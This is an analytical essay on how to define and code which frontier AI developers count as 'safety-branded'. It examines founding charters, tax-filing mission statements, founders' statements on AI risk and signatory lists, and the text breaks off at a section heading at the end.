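# Deciding which frontier AI developers count as safety-branded

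## What the label means and what a rule for it must specify

Some companies that build the most capable AI systems have a reputation for taking AI's dangers seriously. Commentators often treat them as a group and ask whether they behave better than their rivals. An AI developer is safety-branded if its founding, founders, legal structure, messaging or staff identify it with preventing serious harm from AI. The label does not mean that the company is safe, and people who use it often disagree about which companies deserve it.

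That disagreement can reverse the answer, even when everyone uses the same scores. Suppose an assessor scores four companies' safety conduct out of 100 and gives them 80, 60, 50 and 10. One reader counts only the top scorer as safety-branded, because it alone has a charter about AI risk. The other three average 40, so the safety-branded company leads by 40 points. Another reader goes by what founders have said and also counts the lowest scorer, whose founder has warned about AI catastrophe for years. The two safety-branded companies then average 45 and the other two average 55, so the safety-branded group trails by 10 points.

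The outcome measure is each company's conduct score. The unlabelled companies form the comparison group, and the gap is the labelled companies' mean score minus the comparison group's mean. One such measure is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which an expert panel grades AI companies' safety practices twice a year. It covered nine companies in July 2026, which can be split into a labelled group and a comparison group in 510 ways. Most of those splits are hard to justify, but several have a decent argument behind them, and a reader who picks one by feel will tend to pick one that suits their preferred conclusion. The remedy is a coding rule, which is a written instruction that turns evidence about a company into a yes, a no or a score, and that applies to every company alike.

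### The companies

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest current capability. The cutoff is a matter of choice. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets it at performance no more than a year behind the state of the art. California's transparency law, SB 53, instead counts any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The Future of Life Institute started from a public leaderboard, considered continued investment, and made sure to include at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia.

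Ten companies are the candidates for the label or for the comparison group:

- Anthropic makes the Claude models, and its shares have traded on the Nasdaq exchange since 19 November 2026, according to Anthropic (2026).
- OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it.
- Google DeepMind is Google's AI division and makes the Gemini models.
- Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, makes the Muse models.
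- xAI, which Elon Musk founded, makes the Grok models.
- Mistral is a French company that releases open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.
- DeepSeek is a Chinese developer that also releases open-weight models.
- Alibaba Cloud, the cloud-computing arm of the Chinese group Alibaba, makes the Qwen models.
- Z.ai is a Chinese company that makes the GLM models.
- Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is the start-up of Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI; it has raised $7 billion and has offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026).

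SSI is an awkward member of the list because it can earn the label without having a score to contribute to the gap. FutureSearch (2026), which publishes forecasts, found that by 14 November 2026 the company had released no model, product or paper in its 29-month history, and FutureSearch still knew of no model on 25 November. Brundage and colleagues' definition requires measurable performance, which SSI has not shown. Under SB 53, a training run already in progress would be enough to qualify, but outsiders cannot see whether one exists. The AI Safety Index does not include SSI.

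A company is contested if it gets the label under some reasonable rules but not others. The main cases are OpenAI, Google DeepMind, SSI and xAI.

### Brand, intention and conduct

When people talk about a "safe AI company", they usually conflate how the company appears (brand), what its leaders are trying to do (intention) and what it does (conduct), such as the tests it runs before a release, the incidents it reports and the promises it keeps.

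Anthropic shows how easily intention, brand and conduct mix. *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (ABC News, 2026) describes the intention of its seven founders, who left OpenAI to build a company that put safety more clearly first. It also describes a public commitment to safety and transparency, which is brand. On conduct, it reports that a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned in September 2026 and wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", and that the nonprofit evaluator METR found Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answers that the company could go faster still but uses the extra time to build its models properly. A reader can accept the account of the founders' motives and still agree with Coxon about the company's conduct.

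A company can have a safety brand without intending to prioritize safety. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) lists reputation among the incentives for safety research, since a company with a better reputation for safe development will probably find it easier to attract talent and customers. Even a company with no special concern about AI risk therefore has a commercial reason to look concerned. *Safetywashing* (2024) describes one way companies can do this, which is to report safety metrics that rise with general capability and so pass off ordinary capability gains as safety progress.

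A company's intentions also don't determine its conduct. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* left company values out of its analysis, partly because it was unclear how a wish to reduce large-scale risks would translate into research priorities, and partly because rising financial stakes might make companies more profit-driven. The Future of Life Institute concludes that leaders' reassuring messages at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverge from the companies' commercial conduct and stance on legislation, which makes stated commitments "an unreliable proxy" for practice. The institute has a position of its own, however. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that it has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk. The article also reports Mistral's complaint that the institute's index penalises open models, whose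 users can build in their own controls. Someone who agrees with Mistral would need a different outcome measure, however the companies were grouped.

A comparison can show whether brand or intention predicts conduct only if the researcher fixes the label without looking at the conduct. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) shows how this order can be reversed. Its highest and lowest mean scores were 34 points apart, but with ten evaluations per model, no model differed significantly from the others after correction for multiple comparisons. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon and Google still made up the top tier. The paper suggests this may be because Anthropic has made safety central to its "public identity", OpenAI learns from user feedback, and Google has responded to internal testing and public incidents. These explanations may be true, but nobody would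 have cited Anthropic's public identity as a reason if its models had finished last. Each explanation was proposed after the ranking and fits one company.

Circularity is a more obvious form of the same fault. It means using one fact both to give a company the label and to score its conduct. If a researcher labels the companies that publish thorough safety tests as safety-branded, and then scores all companies on how thorough their safety tests are, the labeled companies will score higher however they otherwise behave.

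The label could be based on a developer's brand or on its intentions. Brand is easier to code because it is public. Intentions can't be observed directly, so coders have to infer them from charters and founders' statements, which also serve as publicity.

### The five parts of a coding rule

A usable rule specifies an attribute, the admissible evidence, a threshold, a legal entity and a date. If the rule omits any of these, each coder will decide it on their own.

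The attribute, meaning the property a company must have, needs to be more specific than "concerned with safety," because people use that phrase for different harms. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The Future of Life Institute also discusses chatbot users who harmed themselves. A company might be known for work on the first kind of harm but not the second.

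To define admissible evidence, the rule must list the documents that count and specify what to do when they are missing. Five of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index answered the institute's survey. If survey replies count as evidence for the label, the rule must specify whether a missing reply counts as "no" or "unknown" for the other four, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI.

The threshold is how much evidence a developer needs to count as safety-branded. Anthropic describes its mission as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit, without using the word "safety" or "harm". A coder who requires an explicit commitment to preventing harm could reasonably answer no from this statement alone, while one who accepts any promise to benefit humanity would answer yes. The second coder must then accept the same promise from every other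 developer.

The legal entity matters because products, divisions and parent companies share names. Google DeepMind is part of Google, so a rule about charters must specify whose charter the coder should read. xAI is harder because sources name it differently. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*, call Grok's maker SpaceXAI, while the AI Safety Index of the same month grades "xAI". California's legislators faced a similar problem in defining company size. In the text that AGORA reproduces, a "large" frontier developer is one whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeds $500 million a year. An affiliate is any person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it. A rule for the label might sensibly exclude parents and affiliates, provided it does so for every company.

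Finally, the rule must specify the date as of which it classifies a company, because companies change, sometimes quickly. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models and gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026.

Changing only the date in a coding rule can change a company's label. Larkfield AI, an invented company, was founded in 2021 with a charter that named preventing serious harm from AI as one of its purposes. In June 2024, its shareholders removed that purpose from the charter. A coding rule labels Larkfield AI, Inc. safety-branded if its charter, as in force on 1 January 2024, names that purpose. The company qualifies under this rule, but it would not if the date were 1 January 2025, even with the same attribute, evidence, threshold and entity.

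Suppose an assessor then scores Larkfield's conduct at 30 in mid-2025, another safety-branded company's at 70, and two unlabelled companies' at 50 and 40. If the rule uses the 2024 date, Larkfield is in the labelled group, and the gap between the group averages is 50 minus 45, or 5 points. If it uses the 2025 date, Larkfield is in the comparison group, and the gap is 70 minus 40, or 30 points. The earlier date suits a study of what becomes of companies that start with such a charter, while the later date suits a study of companies that still have one.

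### Three tests for a criterion

A criterion is one kind of evidence for giving or refusing the label, such as legal form or founders' statements. Before relying on one, a researcher should check that it distinguishes between the companies, that two coders would apply it the same way, and that it is independent of the outcome measure.

A criterion can't separate companies if they all pass it. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all published safety frameworks, the documents in which companies set out how they will manage severe risks, and SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish one. Having a framework therefore no longer distinguishes among the big American developers, though it may once have. A criterion that only one company passes does separate the field, but it supports few conclusions because the gap between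 that company and the rest reflects everything peculiar to that company. If the label had no connection with conduct, a single labelled company would rank first of nine by luck one time in nine, whereas three labelled companies would take the top three places one time in 84.

To test agreement, two people apply the written rule to the same evidence without conferring. Raw agreement overstates a rule's reliability when most answers are no. Suppose each coder labels two of the nine companies, and only one company is on both lists. They agree about seven companies, or 77.8 per cent, but coders who each picked two companies at random would agree 65.4 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard correction for chance, divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible. Here that is (0.778 − 0.654) / (1 − 0.654), or about 0.36, which is poor on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect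 agreement. SB 53 similarly requires California's Department of Technology, when it reviews the law's definitions each year, to aim for ones that are "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer". A criterion that depends on private knowledge of a company's culture would fail both that standard and the two-coder test.

Independence is the hardest of the three to secure, because the people who design outcome measures and the people who assign the label are interested in the same things. The AI Safety Index has indicators for legal structures that put safety over profit, published safety research, and leaders who publicly acknowledge catastrophic risk. A researcher who labels companies on any of those grounds and then compares their overall index scores counts some facts twice. The overlap is hard to remove because the Future of Life Institute's reviewers grade whole domains and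 weigh the indicators inside them as they see fit, so a critic can exclude an indicator only by dropping its entire domain. The reviewers also presumably know the companies' reputations, which may affect the grades they give.

### Different purposes, different rules

No single rule suits every use of the label. A researcher who wants to know whether a founding mission matters should use only evidence from the company's founding, even if the company has since changed beyond recognition, because that change is part of what the study examines. The label must also be independent of the outcome the study measures.

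A job seeker deciding where to work on AI safety needs a label that describes the company as it is now, or perhaps only the team that is hiring. The job seeker can also relax the independence test, because the aim is to predict how an employer will behave, and past conduct is fair evidence for that. But companies cultivate a reputation for safety partly to attract recruits, so job seekers have reason to set a high threshold and to discount anything a company can say without giving something up.

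If the label is used to check advertising, the threshold for applying it should be low. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. An official enforcing such a ban wants to identify every company as soon as it makes a safety claim, then compare the claim with the company's conduct. Sincerity matters only if the company invokes the good-faith exception, and a company that never mentions safety is left out even if it is careful.

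## Founding documents

A company's founding documents usually state its purpose, and they are the earliest evidence of whether it counts as safety-branded. Under this criterion, a coder collects the company's first certificate of incorporation, any early charter and its launch statement, then checks whether they name preventing harm from AI as one of the company's purposes.

Some founding documents are more binding than others. Founders file a certificate of incorporation with a state to create the company, and its purpose clause can limit what directors may do with the company's money. Amending the certificate takes a formal vote and another filing, so every change leaves a record. In a launch post, the company only announces its purpose to recruits, donors and journalists, and it can edit the post later without telling them.

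Binding texts have a drawback too, because most of them contain nothing useful. An ordinary American company can give its purpose as only "any lawful business". Nonprofits have to be more specific, and so do benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose charters commit them to a public benefit as well as to shareholders. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared the structures of seven AI companies. It listed a purpose for Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, but described DeepSeek, Meta and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) only as for-profit companies. A coder who gives those three a "no" is mostly recording their legal form and learns little about their founders' attitude to harm.

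### OpenAI's founding texts and Charter

OpenAI's founders produced one document of each kind in the same week, and a coder gets a different answer from each.

OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), filed with California's charity registry, includes the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, dated 8 December 2015. The certificate states OpenAI's purpose as "funding for research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence". It adds that the technology "will benefit the public" and that OpenAI will try to open-source it where applicable. The purpose clause does not mention safety or harm, but it is the text with legal force, because the certificate restricts OpenAI to the purposes in that clause and irrevocably dedicates its property to them.

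The launch post followed three days later. OpenAI (2015) described its goal as advancing digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity, without needing to make a financial return. The post mentioned safety once, where the founders wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), published the same day, and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) both reproduce this wording. The version on OpenAI's website now reads "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". This edit, which the page does not mark, removed the post's only use of "safe" in any form. A coder searching for the word would find it in the 2015 copies but not on OpenAI's own site, so a rule that accepts launch statements as evidence should require a copy from the time.

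Even the original wording is weak evidence of safety branding. The stated goal is benefit, and "safely" limits how widely OpenAI would share AI. A more generous reader could point to the founders' warning, further down, about how much human-level AI "could damage society if built or used incorrectly", and to their hope of building an institution that would put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interest.

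By August 2017 OpenAI was giving safety more emphasis, describing itself on the California form as wanting to "help the world build safe AI technology". The registry's file also contains OpenAI's binding statement of purpose, which does not use the word "safe".

The fullest early statement is OpenAI's 2018 Charter. Its mission sentence commits OpenAI to ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity", but doesn't mention safety. OpenAI uses AGI to mean largely self-directed systems that do most paid work better than people can. In the Charter's next sentence, OpenAI undertakes to try to build "safe and beneficial AGI". Safety is also one of the Charter's four headings, under which OpenAI commits to doing the research needed to make AGI safe.

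The OpenAI Charter also contains an unusual promise to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. OpenAI was worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for adequate safety precautions. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

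For a coder, this promise is better evidence than repeated use of the word "safe", because OpenAI would lose its lead and perhaps its business by keeping it. But the promise is hard to enforce, because OpenAI decides which rivals count as value-aligned and estimates their chances of success. An outsider could not easily show that OpenAI had ignored the promise when its conditions were met.

The rule also has to state how early a document must be to count as founding, because OpenAI's classification depends on it. OpenAI wrote that its Charter reflected a strategy "refined over the past two years", which makes it an early document but hardly a founding one. If the rule admits only texts from a company's first twelve months, the Charter's stop-and-assist promise doesn't count, and the case for including OpenAI depends on one adverb in a launch post. With a three-year window, the promise counts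 and OpenAI easily qualifies.

### The word "safely" in OpenAI's tax filings

American charities file a yearly return, Form 990, that asks them to describe their mission. It is more formal than a launch post but less formal than a certificate of incorporation. An officer signs it under penalty of perjury, and Willison (2026) points out in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* that the IRS can use the description to judge whether a nonprofit is sticking to its mission.

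OpenAI's tax return for 2024 omitted "safely" from the mission statement. Ebrahim, in *In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift*, took this as a sign that OpenAI now put profit ahead of safety. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, wrote that every previous filing had contained "safely".

That is wrong, and the list of past wordings in the same article contradicts it. Willison extracted the mission line from all nine returns, for 2016 to 2024, and "safely" is in only two of them. In the first return OpenAI wanted to "help the world build safe AI technology". In the one for 2021 it took on the job itself and aimed to "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology". Copies of the returns for 2020 and 2021 on the data sites Siviq and Intellispect have "safe" but not "safely". The adverb arrived with OpenAI's *Return of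 Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2022, in which the mission is to build AI that "safely benefits humanity", and it stayed in OpenAI's return for 2023. (The count of six changes is off as well. There were six wordings, so five changes.)

"Safely" appeared in two of the nine filings, and "safe AI technology" in eight. OpenAI's return for 2024, signed in November 2025, omits both from the mission line, along with the phrase about being unconstrained by a need for financial return. In one way this is a bigger loss than the headlines suggested, because "safe AI technology" had been there from the start. But the new wording is the Charter's mission sentence, which had lacked any safety word since 2018. Gioino quotes OpenAI's explanation that it had rephrased its mission and that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal".

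The result also depends on which part of a document the coder reads. The mission line of OpenAI's 2024 tax return dropped its mention of safety, but the account of the year's work further down still gives building AI that "safely benefits humanity" as the reason for setting up a safety committee. In autumn 2025, three weeks before it signed that return, OpenAI signed an agreement with California over its restructuring. According to the California Attorney General's *Final Executed MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025), the certificate of OpenAI's for-profit company requires the board to consider only the mission, and no stockholder interest, on "safety and security issues". This added a mention of safety to OpenAI's binding documents, since the purpose clause of its 2015 certificate had none.

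### Anthropic, SSI, DeepMind and xAI

Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' governance, obtained Anthropic's certificates of incorporation, which state its legal purpose, from the state of Delaware and shared them. In the earliest, from 2021, Anthropic promises to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI" for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", as Willison (2026) reports. Every later version up to 2024 ends instead with the "long term benefit of humanity". The clause leaves directors some discretion because Anthropic is a benefit corporation and, as Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains, Delaware law permits them to balance the public benefit against stockholders' financial interests.

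Safe Superintelligence (SSI) announced its safety mission emphatically but has no known legal purpose. Its founders' launch statement of June 2024 called safe superintelligence "our mission, our name, and our entire product road map". They described building it as the most important technical problem of the time and said their business model would shield the work from short-term commercial pressure. Hetzner (2024), in *Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI after mutinying against Sam Altman*, noted that they did not reveal what legal structure, if any, would provide this protection. Under a rule that admits only binding texts, SSI's entry is "unknown", so it doesn't count as safety-branded despite its name.

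DeepMind is older than the others, and its founding texts are less helpful. Its founders started it in London in 2010, four years before Google bought it, and said its aim was to solve intelligence and then use that to solve everything else. This slogan is about capability, whatever the founders privately thought about risk. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* identifies Anthropic as a Delaware company. DeepMind isn't one, so a coder would have to look for its papers in the British companies register. Those papers may not settle much, because British companies formed since October 2009 have not had to state a purpose. The Future of Life Institute's comparison describes DeepMind only as part of Google.

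xAI, by contrast, did register a purpose. It filed in Nevada as a benefit corporation, a status it later changed, and the Future of Life Institute, citing press reports, gives the purpose as "to advance human scientific discovery and deepen understanding of the universe". Elon Musk's launch message in July 2023 was similar. To connect understanding the universe with preventing harm, a coder would need Musk's own views on AI risk, which are evidence about a founder and belong under a different criterion.

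### A keyword rule and a rule that reads for meaning

The simplest rule for founding documents is a keyword search. The coder checks the purpose clause of the earliest certificate and answers yes if it contains "safe", "safely" or "safety". Unlike most rules in this field, this one guarantees that two coders with the same document will agree.

However, the rule labels no developer as safety-branded, so there is no labelled group from which to calculate a gap. Anthropic fails because "responsibly" isn't on the rule's word list. OpenAI's 2015 certificate and xAI's registered purpose also fail, and SSI and DeepMind have no known clause to search.

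Admitting launch statements brings in OpenAI (from the 2015 copies), SSI and Anthropic, which introduced itself in 2021 as an AI safety and research company. But a company can easily use the word in an announcement, and it can appear for irrelevant reasons, so a developer that promised to keep customers' data safe would pass. The choice of document can also change the result for a single company. Anthropic has elsewhere given its mission as ensuring that the world "safely" makes the transition through transformative AI, so a coder who treated that as the founding purpose would reach the opposite result from one who used its certificate.

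The alternative is to ask whether the text commits the company, in whatever words, to avoiding serious harm from AI. By this test, Anthropic can pass on its certificate alone, because responsible development of a powerful technology presumably includes not hurting people with it. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* also reports that the founders wanted a legal design that would commit the company to "safety and responsibility".

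A second coder could reasonably decide that the clause doesn't meet the criterion. "Responsibly" describes how the work is done, and the stated purpose is to improve humanity, which almost any technology company could claim. This coder might also object to using the founders' account of their design to interpret the clause, since the criterion is supposed to apply to the document itself. The table shows how two careful coders might read seven texts. The narrow reader counts a text only if safety or harm is part of how it defines the company's purpose. The broad reader also counts a text that makes care about harm part of how the company works.

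| Text | Binding? | Contains "safe"? | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's early slogan | No | No | No | No |
| OpenAI's certificate, 2015 | Yes | No | No | No |
| OpenAI's launch post, 2015 copy | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| OpenAI's Charter, 2018 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic's certificate, 2021 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| xAI's registered purpose | Yes | No | No | No |
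| SSI's launch statement, 2024 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The two readers agree on five of the seven texts. The narrow reader answers yes for two texts and the broad reader for four, so they would agree on about 47 per cent of the texts by chance. Cohen's kappa is a moderate 0.46. The readers disagree on OpenAI's launch text and on Anthropic's only binding text. If binding texts alone count, the broad reader labels only Anthropic safety-branded, and the narrow reader labels no developer that way.

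The coders could reduce their disagreement by asking what conduct each text rules out. Suppose a company rushed out a model that it knew might help someone build a weapon. That would be hard to reconcile with developing AI "responsibly", but it wouldn't obviously conflict with advancing scientific discovery. Anthropic's clause therefore passes this test and xAI's fails, as most readers would probably expect. The result for OpenAI's certificate is less clear. One coder could argue that the release breaches the clause because technology that harms the public does not "benefit the public", while another could argue that the product might still do more good than harm overall. The rule therefore needs an extra instruction that a bare promise of benefit doesn't count, because otherwise nearly every company with a stated purpose would count as safety-branded.

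### Whether to fix the label at founding

The argument for using only founding texts is that they predate the conduct a study sets out to explain. OpenAI's founders could not have written its 2015 certificate to suit a 2026 safety score, and a coder cannot remove a company's label because it later behaved badly. The label is not fully independent of the safety scores, because the Future of Life Institute records companies' purposes when it compares their legal structures, and its reviewers can consider this information when grading.

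The argument against using founding documents is that they may no longer guide anyone. OpenAI said in its application for tax exemption that it did not plan "to play any role in developing commercial products", according to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. That document would be an odd description of OpenAI today. Ebrahim adds that it is hard to hold a board to a safety mission when the current mission doesn't mention safety.

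OpenAI may also have dropped its promise to step aside. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April by the company's chief executive, sets out five principles for OpenAI and omits the promise. Altman writes that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to collaborate with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further. This is much weaker than a promise to stop competing. Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals* (2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside. But the Charter, including the promise, was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026. Altman also committed to being open about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", and the new text neither withdraws the promise nor explains its absence. A coder should probably enter the promise as "unclear".

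These changes are a good reason not to use founding texts to describe a company as it is now, but a weaker reason to use its current mission statement instead, because mission wording changes for reasons that may have little to do with how a company treats risk. A keyword coder who checked OpenAI's tax returns for "safely" each year would have given it the label only for 2022 and 2023. It's hard to believe OpenAI became a safety-minded company in 2022 and stopped being one two years later. The missing promise is more telling than the missing adverb, because keeping the promise would have required OpenAI to give something up.

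Anthropic also changed its legal purpose after 2021, but the change did not alter the keyword rule's result or either reader's answer in the table. A rule can handle amendments by coding each version and noting only those that change the result.

A study of origins should keep the founding label fixed. It should record the first binding text and the first announcement in separate columns, and keep later versions as data about drift. If OpenAI qualifies as safety-branded because of its launch post and later scores badly, its score should lower the labelled group's average, because the study is meant to test whether a founding purpose lasts.

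## What founders have said about AI risk

Founding documents often omit the reasons for starting a company, so a coder can turn to what the founders said. Under this criterion, a company counts as safety-branded if its founders said, before or around its founding, that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and gave this as a reason for starting the company.

A weak rule for counting a developer as safety-branded requires only that its founders believed AI could kill everyone. A strong rule also requires that this belief led them to start the company. A company whose founders held the belief but started it for the money or the science would pass only the weak rule.

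Both versions need a cutoff date. One year after the founding is reasonable, because founders who explain much later why they started the company know what it has become known for, and that may affect how they remember their reasons.

### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman in November 2010, was one of the first founders to warn about AI. In written answers to an interviewer in 2011, he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second. Asked how likely badly built AI was to cause human extinction, Legg put the chance of extinction within about a year of human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and added that nobody had a good estimate.

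These answers show what Legg believed, but not why he helped start DeepMind. He did say that trying to make AI safe before building it was a chicken-and-egg problem, since nobody yet knew how such a system would work. A generous coder could treat that as a safety reason for doing the research, though Legg did not connect it to the company.

Hassabis's early statements are even less help. Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* describes a conference talk from August 2010 in which Hassabis first showed the company's name in public. The talk was about using neuroscience to build AGI, and Hodson mentions no warning in it. By Hodson's account, Hassabis's real purpose was to meet Peter Thiel, the investor who funded the conference. Thiel had said a year earlier that his biggest fear was that the technology would take too long to arrive, and he later supplied £1.4 million of the £2 million DeepMind raised.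 A founder seeking Thiel's money had little reason to dwell on extinction, so the lack of a warning is weak evidence about what Hassabis believed.

Better evidence of concern comes from a few years later. Before Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the two companies signed an agreement that gave an ethics board control of any AGI that DeepMind built, according to Hodson's source. Legg also regularly raised the dangers with job applicants. Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, told TIME that her conversations with him had made her worry about her children's future. Both accounts suggest that the founders took the risk seriously, but neither shows that they started the company because of it.

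Before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman wrote in *Machine intelligence, part 1* (2015) that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In the second part, he called for regulation under which governments would monitor progress, require safeguards during development and fund groups that complied, especially for safety research. He did not propose starting a laboratory, so the two posts alone would satisfy only the weak version.

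In a joint interview with Altman on the day OpenAI launched, Elon Musk said he had been worried about AI for some time. He said that he and others had discussed how to make a good outcome more likely, and had concluded that a nonprofit with a strong focus on safety would help. Because this public statement from launch day ties OpenAI's founding to concern about AI, OpenAI passes the strong version of the test.

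### Anthropic, SSI and xAI

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and launched their company in 2021. In a 2023 interview, Dario Amodei attributed the move to two beliefs that he and his colleagues had held more strongly than most people at OpenAI. The first was that models would keep improving with more computing power. The second was that computing power alone would not give models good values, so developers also needed to work on safety. This is a safety motive, although it is combined with a belief that scaling would keep working.

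It also came two years after Anthropic's launch. In the company's funding announcement of May 2021, Amodei spoke of building more capable, general and reliable systems and deploying them in ways that benefit people, which barely counts as a warning. A coder who enforced the one-year limit would therefore have weaker evidence of motive for Anthropic than for OpenAI. This is odd, since Anthropic is the company people most often call safety-minded. It probably reflects how publicly Altman and Musk worried in 2015 more than any difference in belief.

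In July 2023, while both worked at OpenAI, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike wrote that superintelligence could lead to humanity's disempowerment or even extinction. Eleven months later, Sutskever launched Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They named the company after the problem they meant to solve.

In 2014, long before he started xAI, Musk told an audience at MIT that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat. xAI's registered purpose concerns scientific discovery, but Musk gave a safety reason for the project in a television interview in April 2023, three months before the launch. He said he wanted to build an AI that sought the truth above all. He argued that such a system would be unlikely to wipe out humans, because it would want to understand the universe and humans are an interesting part of it.

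Many safety researchers would find that argument weak, since a curious machine might study people in ways that harm them. But the strong version depends only on whether a founder gave danger as a reason, so a coder who judges how good the reasons are is applying a different rule. xAI passes on Musk's own account. The main doubt is whether he was also, or mostly, trying to catch up with OpenAI.

### Leaders who play the risk down

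Founders' statements about AI risk distinguish some companies from others. Mark Zuckerberg, who founded Facebook (now Meta), dismissed Musk's fears as "hysterical" in 2016 and called the idea that AI was a huge danger "farfetched". *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces a New York Times journalist's request for comment that contains both remarks. Arthur Mensch, a co-founder of Mistral, told the New York Times in 2024 that talk of AGI was about creating God, and that as an atheist he didn't believe in it.

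Mensch and Zuckerberg get a "no" for different reasons. Mensch runs a company he co-founded to build AI models. Zuckerberg started Facebook in 2004 as a social network, so nothing he said around its founding could bear on AI risk, and his 2016 remarks fall far outside any sensible time limit. The rule needs an instruction for companies that took up AI later. One option is to treat the start of their AI work as the founding date and code the statements of whoever began that work.

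The same instruction affects Google DeepMind. Coders read statements by Legg and Hassabis if they treat the developer as DeepMind, but by Larry Page and Sergey Brin if they treat it as Google. Hodson reports that Page once said he had built Google solely to found an AI company, a statement that expresses ambition but doesn't mention danger.

The right entry for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai is "unknown" until someone has searched the founders' interviews in Chinese, though a coder who reads only English would be tempted to enter "no".

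### Three public statements and who signed them

Searching for quotations is slow, and two coders may find different ones. Public statements with lists of signatories are easier to check, and three of them deal directly with catastrophic risk.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. In May the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compared the risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Bove (2023) noted in *Sam Altman and other technologists warn that A.I. poses a 'risk of extinction'* that business leaders at the front of AI development had joined the warning. Futurism named Altman, Hassabis and Sutskever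 among them. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it.

| Founder | Company | Pause letter, March 2023 | Extinction statement, May 2023 | Superintelligence statement, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | No | Yes | No |
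| Sam Altman | OpenAI | No | Yes | No |
| Demis Hassabis | Google DeepMind | No | Yes | No |
| Shane Legg | Google DeepMind | No | Yes | No |
| Ilya Sutskever | OpenAI, SSI | No | Yes | No |
| Elon Musk | OpenAI, xAI | Yes | No | No |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta | No | No | No |
| Arthur Mensch | Mistral | No | No | No |

Most of these founders signed the statement that required nothing specific of them, but not the two that would have stopped their work. Musk was the exception in signing the call for a pause, but a pause would have affected him little. He had incorporated xAI that same month, and it had no model to pause, while OpenAI was well ahead.

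A founder who refuses to sign a public statement on AI risk may still be concerned about it. They could believe that AI might cause extinction but think a six-month pause would be useless, or that a ban would only let less careful developers take the lead. Signatory lists show who publicly endorsed a particular text, and a coder has to infer founders' beliefs from that.

The choice of list also changes which companies get the label. If a coder uses only the extinction statement and looks only at each company's best-known founder, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SSI get the label and xAI doesn't, even though Musk had been warning about AI for nearly a decade. If the coder uses the pause letter and counts any founder, xAI gets the label. So does OpenAI, because Musk co-founded it, even though he was asking it to pause when he signed the letter.

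All three lists appeared after OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were founded, so they can't be used as evidence from those companies' founding. The two from 2023 are early enough to be used for xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek and SSI, which were founded in 2023 or 2024. Signing also overlaps with the AI Safety Index's indicator for leaders' public warnings.

### Which companies each version labels

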